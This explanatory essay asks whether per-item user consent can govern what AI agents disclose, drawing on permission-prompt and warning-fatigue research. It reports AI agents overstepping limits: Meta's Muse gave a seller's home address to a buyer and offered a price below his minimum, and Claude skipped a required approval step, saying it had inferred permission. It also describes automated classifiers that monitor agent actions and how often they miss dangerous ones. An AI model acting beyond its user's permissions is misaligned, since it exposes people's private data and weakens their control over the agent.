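# Can granular user consent govern what AI agents disclose?

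## What per-item consent is and what AI agents disclose

Per-item consent means a person decides separately on each kind of data, each recipient or each action, instead of accepting everything in one blanket agreement. Phones use it when an app first requests camera access, websites use it for cookies, and many AI agents now use it too. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks using tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. It often passes personal information to a third party, such as a shop, a stranger or another company's software. Each transfer is a disclosure, and the usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses the transfer.

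### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, an AI agent that Meta had launched on September 8, deal with the buyers. Muse accepted one man's offer and gave him Robb's home address when he asked for it, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. Within a day of the listing the man was outside Robb's building, but Robb was out. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, takes the times from a screenshot that Robb posted. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. An automatic reply at 9:27 told him "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 he left and gave Robb a negative rating.

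Robb had entered the address himself as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to a Business Insider account relayed in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026). But Robb says that Muse never asked him whether it could share the address or arrange a visit. In Meta's first reply, David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that the company had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. As Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, this reply left Robb's own case open.

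By October, Robb had learned from Meta that he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, and that his pickup address was part of a template for replying to prospective buyers. He told Grantham-Philips that he had expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, whatever the setting.

This was a reasonable expectation. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), promises that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions "like sending an email or making a purchase". Most readers would probably also count sending a Marketplace message containing a home address as a sensitive action. Robb also regularly reviews consumer technology (Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, 2026), so he was better placed than most users to understand the setting.

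Muse's design may explain why no prompt appeared. A separate program called Sentinel inspects whatever Muse tries to send out. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and prompts the user only if it finds none. If so, an "always allow" for Marketplace would count as a policy, and Muse would send the message with the address without a prompt. Robb and Meta could then both be right, because he would have authorised the disclosure without being asked about it.

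A defender of per-item consent could fairly cite this case as support. Robb had set a rule in advance for a whole class of later cases, and asking him that evening whether to give this buyer his address would quite possibly have prevented the whole episode. But an agent would have to ask such questions constantly. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that, according to Meta's executives, people who are asked about every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them.

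### How a disclosure arises inside a task

An ordinary chatbot produces one answer to one prompt. An agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop. The model reads the current state of the task and writes the next action, a program executes it, and the result becomes part of what the model reads next. A tool is any software that the model can call in this way. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, send email and pay with a one-time card number. Agent memory is information from earlier conversations and tasks that the system stores and later supplies to the model. In Meta's example, Muse retrieves guests' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party.

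A user might tell an AI agent to "sell my keyboard" without mentioning an address. A few steps into the task, a buyer asks where to collect the item. At that point the model's input contains the listing, the buyer's messages and a reply template with the seller's address in it. A helpful reply includes the address, so the model writes it into a message and the messaging tool sends it. The disclosure is a few words inside a tool call, incidental to the sale, and the seller never specifically decided to make it.

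Robb plainly let Muse have his address, but whether he also let Muse give it to a particular person is a separate question. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of what agents pass to outside tools, builds on the same principle that authorised access does not imply authorised transfer. The study counts a disclosure as a violation if the purpose is incompatible, the recipient is inappropriate or the information exceeds what the task requires.

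The user could hardly settle all of this beforehand, because each step of the loop depends on the one before. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which deals with agents that search through a user's documents, observes that nobody knows in advance which documents such an agent will touch. *Say Something Else* (2026) concludes that privacy for agents cannot depend on users specifying every sensitive detail ahead of time. The agent cannot fill every remaining gap itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates gaps that an agent can close by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Whether a stranger may come to the door tonight is surely a question for the user.

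*Capable but Careless* (2026) sorts the ways this goes wrong for agents that operate a computer screen. In one class of test scenario, private items sit next to what the agent needs, such as neighbouring calendar entries, and the test is whether the agent picks them up too. In another, the request is vague ("summarise my list") and the agent must infer how much to pass on. In a third, the recipient changes, so content suitable for one person is unsuitable for the next. About 30% of the scenarios plausibly involve at least one failure type besides the one their designers intended. The keyboard sale looks most like the vague request, since "handle my listings" leaves open what Muse may promise and to whom.

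### From installation screens to cookie banners

If nobody can list the disclosures beforehand, a natural response is per-item consent, in which the system asks about each one as it comes up. Phone makers adopted this idea gradually. Before 2015, Google's Android listed everything an app would be able to access at installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. Apple's phones already asked separately when an app first tried to read the user's location, and in 2012 Apple extended this to contacts, calendars and photos. Android 6.0 adopted the same approach in 2015. Under this approach, called ask-on-first-use, the system asks once for a given pairing, such as an app and a data type, and reuses the answer afterwards. Around 2020, both companies added an option to allow access a single time.

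The change brought the question closer to the moment when the data would move, which gave the user some idea of why the app needed it. But the app asked only the first time. Agents now use similar prompts with the same compromise. Anthropic's browser agent, for example, lets a user allow one action or always allow actions on a site.

Cookie banners, unlike phone prompts, originated in law. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to recognise the visitor later. A 2002 European directive gave people a right to refuse cookies that a site did not strictly need, and a 2009 amendment required their consent instead. Websites responded with banners. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, raised the standard for consent, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* that a box the website has already ticked does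 not meet it. The party that wants the data usually chooses a banner's wording and buttons, whereas on a phone the operating system displays the prompt and the app waits for the answer.

The GDPR sets four conditions for valid consent:

- It is freely given, so the person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it.
- It is specific to a stated purpose.
- It is informed: the person knows at least who will process the data and why.
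- It is unambiguous, which takes a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence and inactivity do not count.

A person must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

The regulation probably does not apply to a private sale in Toronto, but its conditions are still useful for judging Robb's consent. Choosing "always allow" was an affirmative act, and as far as anyone knows he was free to refuse and answer the buyers himself. His consent does much worse on the other two conditions, because he did not understand that the setting covered his address. Withdrawing it would not have helped much either, since the buyer had already seen where Robb lived by the time he disconnected Muse from most of his apps. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that there is also "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

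### The five parts of a disclosure

A full description of the disclosure helps explain exactly what went wrong in the sale. Most research on agents and privacy describes disclosures using contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy or control over one's data. A flow is appropriate when all five of its parameters fit the norms of the setting the information came from: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). In an example from *The Claws in Plain Sight*, a postal address is appropriate for arranging a delivery but inappropriate in a request for product support.

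The table below lists the parameters for the keyboard sale. The last column gives a change to each parameter that could alter one's verdict.

| Parameter | In the keyboard sale | A change that could matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Muse, writing from Robb's account | Robb himself, who would know whether he was at home |
| Recipient | A prospective buyer whom Robb did not know | A friend who has visited before |
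| Subject | Robb | A flatmate at the same address who never used Muse |
| Type of information | Home address | A public meeting place |
| Condition of transmission | The buyer asked and Muse had accepted the offer, under "always allow" | Robb has first confirmed the price and the time |

Most of the middle column is unremarkable. People who sell second-hand goods give their addresses to strangers every day, and Robb had put his in a template for that purpose. He objects because he expected the address to go out after he had agreed to a sale, but it went out after Muse had agreed to one.

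This is awkward for any permission that names only a kind of data and a kind of recipient. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a proposal for detecting privacy violations by agents, formalises such a rule. The agent, as sender, holds a profile of pairs (*a*, *v*), where *a* is an attribute such as "diagnosis" and *v* its value, such as "cancer". A function ψ(*a*, *ρ*) determines whether attribute *a* may go to a recipient in role *ρ*. In the sale, ψ(home address, buyer) gives the same result for a buyer whom Robb is expecting at noon and for one who turns up at 9:15 on an evening when he is out. A rule could include more conditions, but somebody would have to think of them.

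Permission can be just as incomplete about the recipient. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) presents 1,500 test cases generated by changing one parameter at a time. In its worked example, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition, and Jordan has given explicit permission to share this. The five versions differ only in who asks: a consulting specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. Jordan's permission is the same in each, but few people would take it to cover all of these recipients.

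So a person may click "allow" on a flow that breaks every norm of its setting, and many flows are appropriate without a click, such as giving a courier the delivery address. The theory also leaves open where the norms come from. *Privacy Conductor* describes two sources in earlier research. Computer scientists translated legislation into formal logic, and later researchers surveyed people about which flows they find appropriate. Per-item consent draws on a third source, the judgment of the person concerned at the moment of disclosure. This is useful because Robb's own view of a late pickup may differ from what most sellers would accept, but it requires Robb to be there and paying attention each time.

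### When a click governs a disclosure

A user's clicks govern what an agent discloses only if the disclosures match what the user would want on reflection and would have been different had the user answered differently. "On reflection" means with time to think and the facts available at that point, but without knowing how things turned out. Otherwise, whether a disclosure passed the test would depend on luck.

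Either condition can hold without the other. If Meta's explanation is right, Robb's click did make a difference, since without "always allow" Sentinel would have had no policy to match and should have prompted him, but the disclosure still wasn't the one he wanted. Conversely, an agent might share only what is suitable no matter what its user clicks. The clicks would then have no effect, and the user would be protected only as long as the agent's judgement stayed good. In Robb's other listing, his answer didn't bind the agent at all. He had set a minimum price, but Muse seemingly indicated to a buyer that he would take $100 less, an error that Meta acknowledged to Grantham-Philips. That error involved price rather than personal data, but an agent could ignore an answer about an address in the same way.

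A click has to get through a series of steps before both conditions hold:

1. The system puts the request to the person, at a rate the person can bear.
2. The person looks at the request before answering.
3. The person can judge it, which includes understanding what will go to whom and what might follow.
4. The person has a preference about it to report.
5. The person can state that preference without the design of the request distorting it.
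6. The answer still fits the later disclosures to which the system applies it.
7. The system obeys the answer.

Consent depends on all seven steps working, so it can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If, for illustration, each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would work together only about 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because someone worn out by prompts will both look less and judge worse. Robb's permission failed when the system applied an old answer to a new situation, and probably before that, when he took "always allow" to cover less than it did.

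Even a click that passes every step covers only one disclosure. It does not cover what a recipient can infer by combining that disclosure with others, and the user cannot consent on behalf of a flatmate who lives at the same address.

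## How agents ask now and how many decisions that makes

Agents vary widely in how often they ask the user. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found three common types of user control. In 16 systems the user sets the agent's scope, such as which folders or accounts it can reach. In 15 the agent asks for approval while it works, and in 14 the user can write a policy in advance. These counts add up to 45, so at least three systems use all three. Only the approval requests are per-item consent. The other two are standing rules, and how much the agent still has to ask under them depends on the product.

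### Five agents in early summer 2026

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They created new accounts, connected the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the experiment, and gave the desktop agents a local folder. They then asked the agents to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks in a fresh session under each available setting. Afterward, they withdrew the permission to see whether the agent could still act.

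| Agent | What the user could choose | What happened in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", a model sometimes approved an action without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer | Whether to allow access, such as reading or deleting files in a folder | The user could not withdraw a permission from a session that already had it |
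| ChatGPT, chat mode | Whether to allow each action | Every action that fell under a permission needed approval, and users could not approve in advance or turn the prompts off |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Prompts, or an automatic reviewer that is off by default | The reviewer, once on, covered every tool in the session |
| ChatGPT, agent mode, which operates a remote browser | Nothing | The agent accessed Gmail and took other actions without any permission setting |

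ChatGPT's chat mode came closest to pure per-item consent, asking the user about everything. Its agent mode, working with the same kind of mailbox, was at the opposite extreme and gave the user no settings to adjust.

With its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request was tagged as not needing approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log supports the finding that Claude skipped approval, and they reproduced the result at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

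A draft stays in the user's own mailbox, so no recipient saw anything, and many people would probably be glad to skip that prompt. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to approve each draft could not.

New Cowork sessions started without the permissions granted in earlier ones, but the old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had their permissions if the user reopened them. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently remove those permissions only through the computer's own access controls, where these existed, or by uninstalling the app. This falls well short of the GDPR's standard for withdrawing consent.

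A walkthrough like this can show that a behaviour occurs, but it gives little evidence of how often users encounter it. The five products are also closed, so Michael and Roesner could only infer their inner workings. Still, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, a 2026 conference paper by Evie Zhang and Ge Wang, examined 18 web agents and found similar problems. By Michael and Roesner's account, it found permissions that were too coarse, and options for revoking them that were missing or deceptive. It also found that the permission that took effect could be broader than the one the user selected. Robb's "always allow" may have involved a similar gap.

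Researchers have mostly tried to make agents ask less. Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 permission systems proposed from 2024 to 2026, and 12 of these are designed so that the user doesn't have to specify permissions directly. Six accept rules in ordinary language, five predict the right policy from the task and its context, and one predicts it from a few of the user's past decisions. Only three ask the user to judge actions as they arise, whereas four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time.

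Twelve of the 21 proposals use deterministic enforcement, meaning that fixed program code or the user's own answer decides whether an action may proceed. Eleven state their rules in a formal language, which makes it possible to check exactly what a rule permits. No proposal fully combines these two properties with a low burden on the user. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allowed.

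### Automated review becomes the default

Part of the table is out of date. Anthropic has since merged two of the five agents, and the combined product is rolling out on its Pro and Max plans (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*). Anthropic has also changed who answers most of the requests.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that needs configuring for each new capability, or by switching off the checks. Auto mode, released in March, added a third option, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews each action in the user's place.

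Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An October 22 update extended it to most Claude apps on the same plans, starting the following week. Safe actions go ahead, and if the classifier blocks a risky one, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

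Claude Code users can still switch modes, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also starts in manual mode, even if nobody chose it, when the selected model does not support automated review or Anthropic has temporarily disabled it.

Claude's default behaviour now resembles what Michael and Roesner found under "Needs approval", except that it has a name and, at least in Claude Code, users can turn it on or off. This answers much of their complaint about transparency, but it doesn't restore per-item consent, because users no longer decide on most actions. Anthropic defends this partly by saying that users approved 97% of the prompts anyway.

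The classifier has rules about where secrets and confidential information may go, and it checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. But it targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It is much less clear whether the classifier would stop an ordinary message to a buyer because the message contained a home address.

### What asking every time would mean on a phone

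Anthropic estimates that manual approval required developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day. Most of these decisions were about commands. The most detailed count of decisions about personal data comes from phones.

In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android to record every time an app used a permission-protected resource, whether the app was visible, and whether the screen was on. Thirty-six people, recruited through a Craigslist advertisement that did not mention privacy, used the modified phones as their main phones for a week.

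The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Most concerned routine matters, such as whether the phone had a network connection. About 75% occurred while the app was running in the background without any visible sign or the phone's screen was off. Android showed an icon when an app was using GPS, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests because apps nearly always got the location in other ways.

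The researchers then examined 12 permissions that earlier work had said should require a prompt, such as access to location, text messages and browser history. Apps made 11,598 requests for these permissions per person per day. Of these, 5,111 exposed sensitive data. The others did not, since an app may, for example, only be checking whether Wi-Fi is on. The exposures averaged 213 an hour, or one about every 17 seconds, which the study rounds to 20. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need more than 14 hours a day to respond to a prompt for each exposure.

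The second half of the study suggests that people would have wanted some of these prompts. The phones had taken occasional screenshots when an app used one of the 12 permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at 10 to 15 of their own screenshots, learned what the app had accessed, and said whether they would have prevented it. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, they thought the app did not need the data for its job. In about a third, they considered the data too private, whatever the app needed.

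Participants would also have blocked a larger share of requests from apps they could not see or otherwise notice (43%) than from apps they could (29%). They would have blocked about 50% of requests made while the screen was off, but the difference from the overall rate of 35% was not statistically significant.

I would not lean heavily on the exact percentages, as a sentence in a lab survey costs nothing.

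Participants who chose to block an access did not lose a working map or weather forecast, and they were sometimes guessing at what an app needed. The study also measured access by apps, and an app that reads a location does not necessarily send it anywhere. But even if the true share were half as large, people would have objected to hundreds of accesses a day that Android allowed without asking, and Android could not have asked about every access.

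### The arithmetic for an agent

An agent is idle between tasks, so it should produce far fewer permission requests than a phone full of apps, but each task can involve several. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that prompts during use suit phones because an app typically needs only a handful of resources. An agent that books a flight may need the traveller's name, date of birth, travel dates and card details. If it stops to ask about each, the user loses much of the benefit of delegating the booking.

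The number of decisions is a simple product. If a person has *d* items of data, *r* recipients and *t* tasks a day, and every task could send every item to every recipient, full per-item consent takes *d* × *r* × *t* decisions. As an illustration, take 8 items, 4 recipients and 5 tasks:

8 × 4 × 5 = 160 decisions a day

At 10 seconds each, the 160 decisions take about 27 minutes. None of these inputs is a measurement, and the result is sensitive to them. If each task sent only 3 items to 2 recipients, the resulting 30 decisions would take 5 minutes. But 10 seconds is not long to work out who a recipient is and what might follow, and at 30 seconds each the original 160 would take 80 minutes. The calculation also leaves out the disruption of being interrupted, which could easily matter more to someone who delegated a task in order to do something else.

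In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor calculated that an American internet user would need roughly 200 hours a year to read the policies of the websites they visited. The illustrative agent user's 27 minutes a day would come to about 162 hours a year, a burden of similar size. People could use a website without reading its policy, but an agent that waits for an answer cannot finish the task without one.

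### Asking less often

A designer can reduce the 160 decisions by putting several items into one request, remembering answers, or both. The table applies these methods to the same example day, assuming that all five tasks involve the same four recipients.

| Method | Decisions | Time at 10 seconds each | What the user can no longer do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about every item, recipient and task | 160 a day | 27 minutes | – |
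| Group the items for each recipient | 20 a day | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Allow the address but refuse the phone number |
| Ask once per task | 5 a day | 50 seconds | Also accept one recipient and refuse another |
| Remember each pairing of item and recipient | 32 in total | 5 minutes 20 seconds, once | Answer differently for a different task |
| Remember one answer per item | 8 in total | 1 minute 20 seconds, once | Also distinguish between recipients |

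Grouping keeps the question close to the disclosure but makes the answer less precise. A user who objects to one of eight items must either allow it or refuse the whole group, and perhaps give up the task. Checkboxes would let the user refuse only that item, but the user would again have eight decisions to make, now on one screen. This would reduce interruptions but save little thought.

Remembering answers further reduces the number of decisions over time. In a phone study, Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that with ask-on-first-use for sensitive data, and separate answers for visible and invisible use, participants would have seen an average of 29 prompts in a week. Requests made while the phone was not in use would have added 7 more. With some 36,000 exposures in a week, each of these 36 answers would have covered about 1,000 exposures.

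The system's accuracy depended on which conditions it remembered with each answer. When the survey asked the same person twice about the same app and permission, the two answers agreed only 51.3% of the time. When the app's visibility was also the same, agreement rose to 83.5%. Remembering visibility therefore recovered much of the lost accuracy and required a modest number of additional prompts.

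For agents, the useful conditions may be harder to record. OAuth, a common standard for giving one service access to an account on another, attaches permission to a type of operation. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives an example in which the user's task is to transfer $100 to Bob, but OAuth grants permission to make transfers in general. An answer saved at that level includes neither the amount nor the recipient.

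Remembering answers also works poorly when the recipients keep changing. If each of the five tasks involved four new recipients, the system would have no earlier pairings to reuse, and the user would again have to make 160 decisions that day. Marketplace buyers keep changing, so an agent must either ask about each new one or apply one answer to them all, as with Robb's "always allow".

Users who tire of the prompts often grant broad permissions themselves. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any command in a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

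## Whether people look before they approve

Asking less often helps only if people read the requests that remain. A user who clicks "allow" without reading has little more protection than one who has switched the prompts off. Researchers have studied this habit since the early years of Android, when phones listed an app's permissions before installing it.

### Android's installation screen

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, asked 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, what they had looked at before their most recent download. Only 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions. The researchers then asked 25 people, in person, to install a coupon app on their own phones. After each person had passed the page that listed the permissions, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people they could classify, four (17%) had looked at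 the permissions, ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten did not know that the list existed.

Three of the people who knew about the list said they had stopped looking at permissions. The participants still took some care in choosing apps, since 22 of the 25 consulted user reviews.

Few people understood the permissions. In the survey, 8 of 302 respondents (3%) correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. In the coffee-shop study, five people (20%) understood most of their app's permissions and paid attention to such lists at least sometimes.

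Felt and colleagues suggest that a minority like this could protect everyone else by writing critical reviews. This could work for an app millions of people install, but no other user can warn you about a message your agent is about to send to one buyer.

A prompt in the middle of a task should be harder to overlook than a list on an installation page. But people also have a stronger reason to dismiss the prompt, because it interrupts what they were doing.

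### Warnings that most people heed

Browser warnings interrupt people in the same way, and they work much better than the Android results suggest. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data from Chrome and Firefox to measure how people responded to 25.4 million warnings, nearly all in May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site anyway. An SSL warning means the browser could not confirm the site's identity when setting up a secure connection.

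| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning, which people clicked through about twice as often as Firefox's.

Akhawe and Felt doubt that the warnings' appearance was the main cause of this gap. They think Firefox's picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title probably contributed, but the two browsers' malware and phishing warnings also looked different and produced much smaller gaps. They also doubt that Firefox's extra clicks explain it, because Chrome required more clicks than Firefox to get past a malware warning, and Chrome users still got past more often.

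Two other differences affect what the percentages measure. Chrome did not let users open certain important sites, such as PayPal, when the identity check failed, so these cases are missing from its count. They could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox also remembered accepted sites by default, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record one refusal and one click-through, a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would record nine click-throughs and a rate of 90%.

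Better evidence on design came later, when Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards the safe option and the share who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

The data also show signs of fatigue. The most common SSL error, an unrecognised issuer, made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, which were much rarer. People also dismissed the common error faster. Overall, about half of those who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read it.

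These results should encourage anyone designing a prompt, but malware warnings are almost always right, so ignoring one is nearly always a mistake. Permission prompts lack this advantage, because approving an agent's request without reading it usually does no harm.

### Three weeks of permission warnings

Habituation is the decline in attention to a message that a person sees repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured it outside the laboratory in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They built an app store and had students use it on their own phones for 15 weekdays. Each day the students had to install and rank three apps, each with a permission warning. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

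The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about five warnings a day. Students who always saw the same design refused 87% of risky apps at the start of the three weeks and 55% at the end. In a second group, the warning's appearance changed each time, and the refusal rate fell only to 76%.

This experiment comes close to testing only whether people look before they approve. The students knew which permissions to refuse and had been clearly told to refuse them, so a lack of understanding or preference cannot explain much of the decline. Some may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, or simply wanted to finish the day's task. But both groups had these reasons, and the decline was much smaller in the group with the changing design. The most likely explanation is that students in the other group gradually stopped looking.

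Each student saw about 71 warnings in total. The illustrative agent user, who faces 160 decisions a day, would reach that number in less than half a day. Attention partly recovered after a day or more without warnings, but someone supervising a busy agent gets no such break.

Even if an agent rarely asks for permission, people may approve its requests out of habit, because its prompts look a lot like the dialogs they have been dismissing for years. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, which can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports an earlier field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who were more likely to accept a consent dialog blindly if it resembled a software licence agreement.

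### What developers say they do

Most evidence on agents comes from software developers, who were among the first to receive these prompts in large numbers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Being selective in this way is sensible if they can tell at a glance which requests need closer attention.

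Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share who did so was lowest, at 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files. It was highest, at 36%, for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, which is how information leaves the user's computer. So developers seem to review an agent's access to secrets more closely than the actions that could disclose them.

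Worrying about privacy did not ensure careful review. In the same survey, 68% of developers were very or extremely worried about leaking personal data. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve something without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%), and the difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the danger is clearly not enough to make people look, though it presumably does not make them careless. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to their code were more careful when approving several risky types of action, including access to personal or customer data.

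All these figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how careful they are, so the figures are probably an upper limit on how much developers look.

### The planted command

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported in August 2026 was up from 93% in its earlier post on auto mode. Anthropic contrasts this with the plans that Claude sometimes presents before starting work, 39% of which users reject.

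The 97% approval rate does not prove that people aren't looking, because someone who studies every command would also approve 97% of them if that many were harmless and useful. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users reject plans more often, which shows that they are willing to say no, but they can reject a plan because they want the work done slightly differently. Claude may propose unsatisfactory plans far more often than unacceptable commands.

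Telling careful approvers from careless ones requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

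143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check had let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

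Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in manual approval doing badly. Its other evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the kind of work they were doing. In the earlier post, the check also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and Anthropic called switching to it "arguably" a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully.

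### From commands to disclosures

The test was about coding, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code, data or reputation of their own to lose. Browser research suggests that this makes people less careful. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning. In another, 53% of all participants clicked through on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. People would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous requests if their own home address were at stake.

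The test also can't distinguish people who didn't look from people who looked and failed to see the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was a prompt that showed a command without its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. "Send your address to this buyer?" is much easier to understand, but it may not strike anyone as dangerous because it looks like an ordinary part of selling a keyboard.

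People who are not programmers did far better in an experiment that resembles per-item consent more closely. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse all 18 actions that an agent proposed during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked them 59.6% of the time. The figures for three of the seven concern personal information:

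- 27 of the 34 refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling.
- 22 refused to let it read their private messages.
- 22 refused to let it read their recent bank transactions.

Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and without that request the overall figure would be 68%. Some of them may well have read the request and liked the idea, so an approval in this experiment doesn't necessarily mean that someone wasn't paying attention.

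Yan's conditions were favourable. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants had just answered questions about what they would want an agent to do, and they saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved suspicion. In everyday use, unwanted requests would be much rarer and the prompts would keep coming. The 59.6% is therefore better evidence of what people can do when fresh and alert than of what they would do day to day.

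So neither rate can be applied directly to disclosures by a consumer's agent. The evidence for the decline with repetition is stronger. Each tester in the coding test saw only one planted command, so the decline there comes from comparing different testers, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. But Vance and colleagues found a similar decline when they followed the same people over time, with requests that included selling their data.

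### When a prompt is worth its cost

A prompt that people often miss can still be worthwhile if it costs little and occasionally prevents serious harm. Whether it is depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the disclosure is unwanted.
- *q* is the chance that the user catches and refuses an unwanted disclosure when asked.
- *L* is the harm that an unwanted disclosure does, in money.
- *c* is the cost of interrupting the user.

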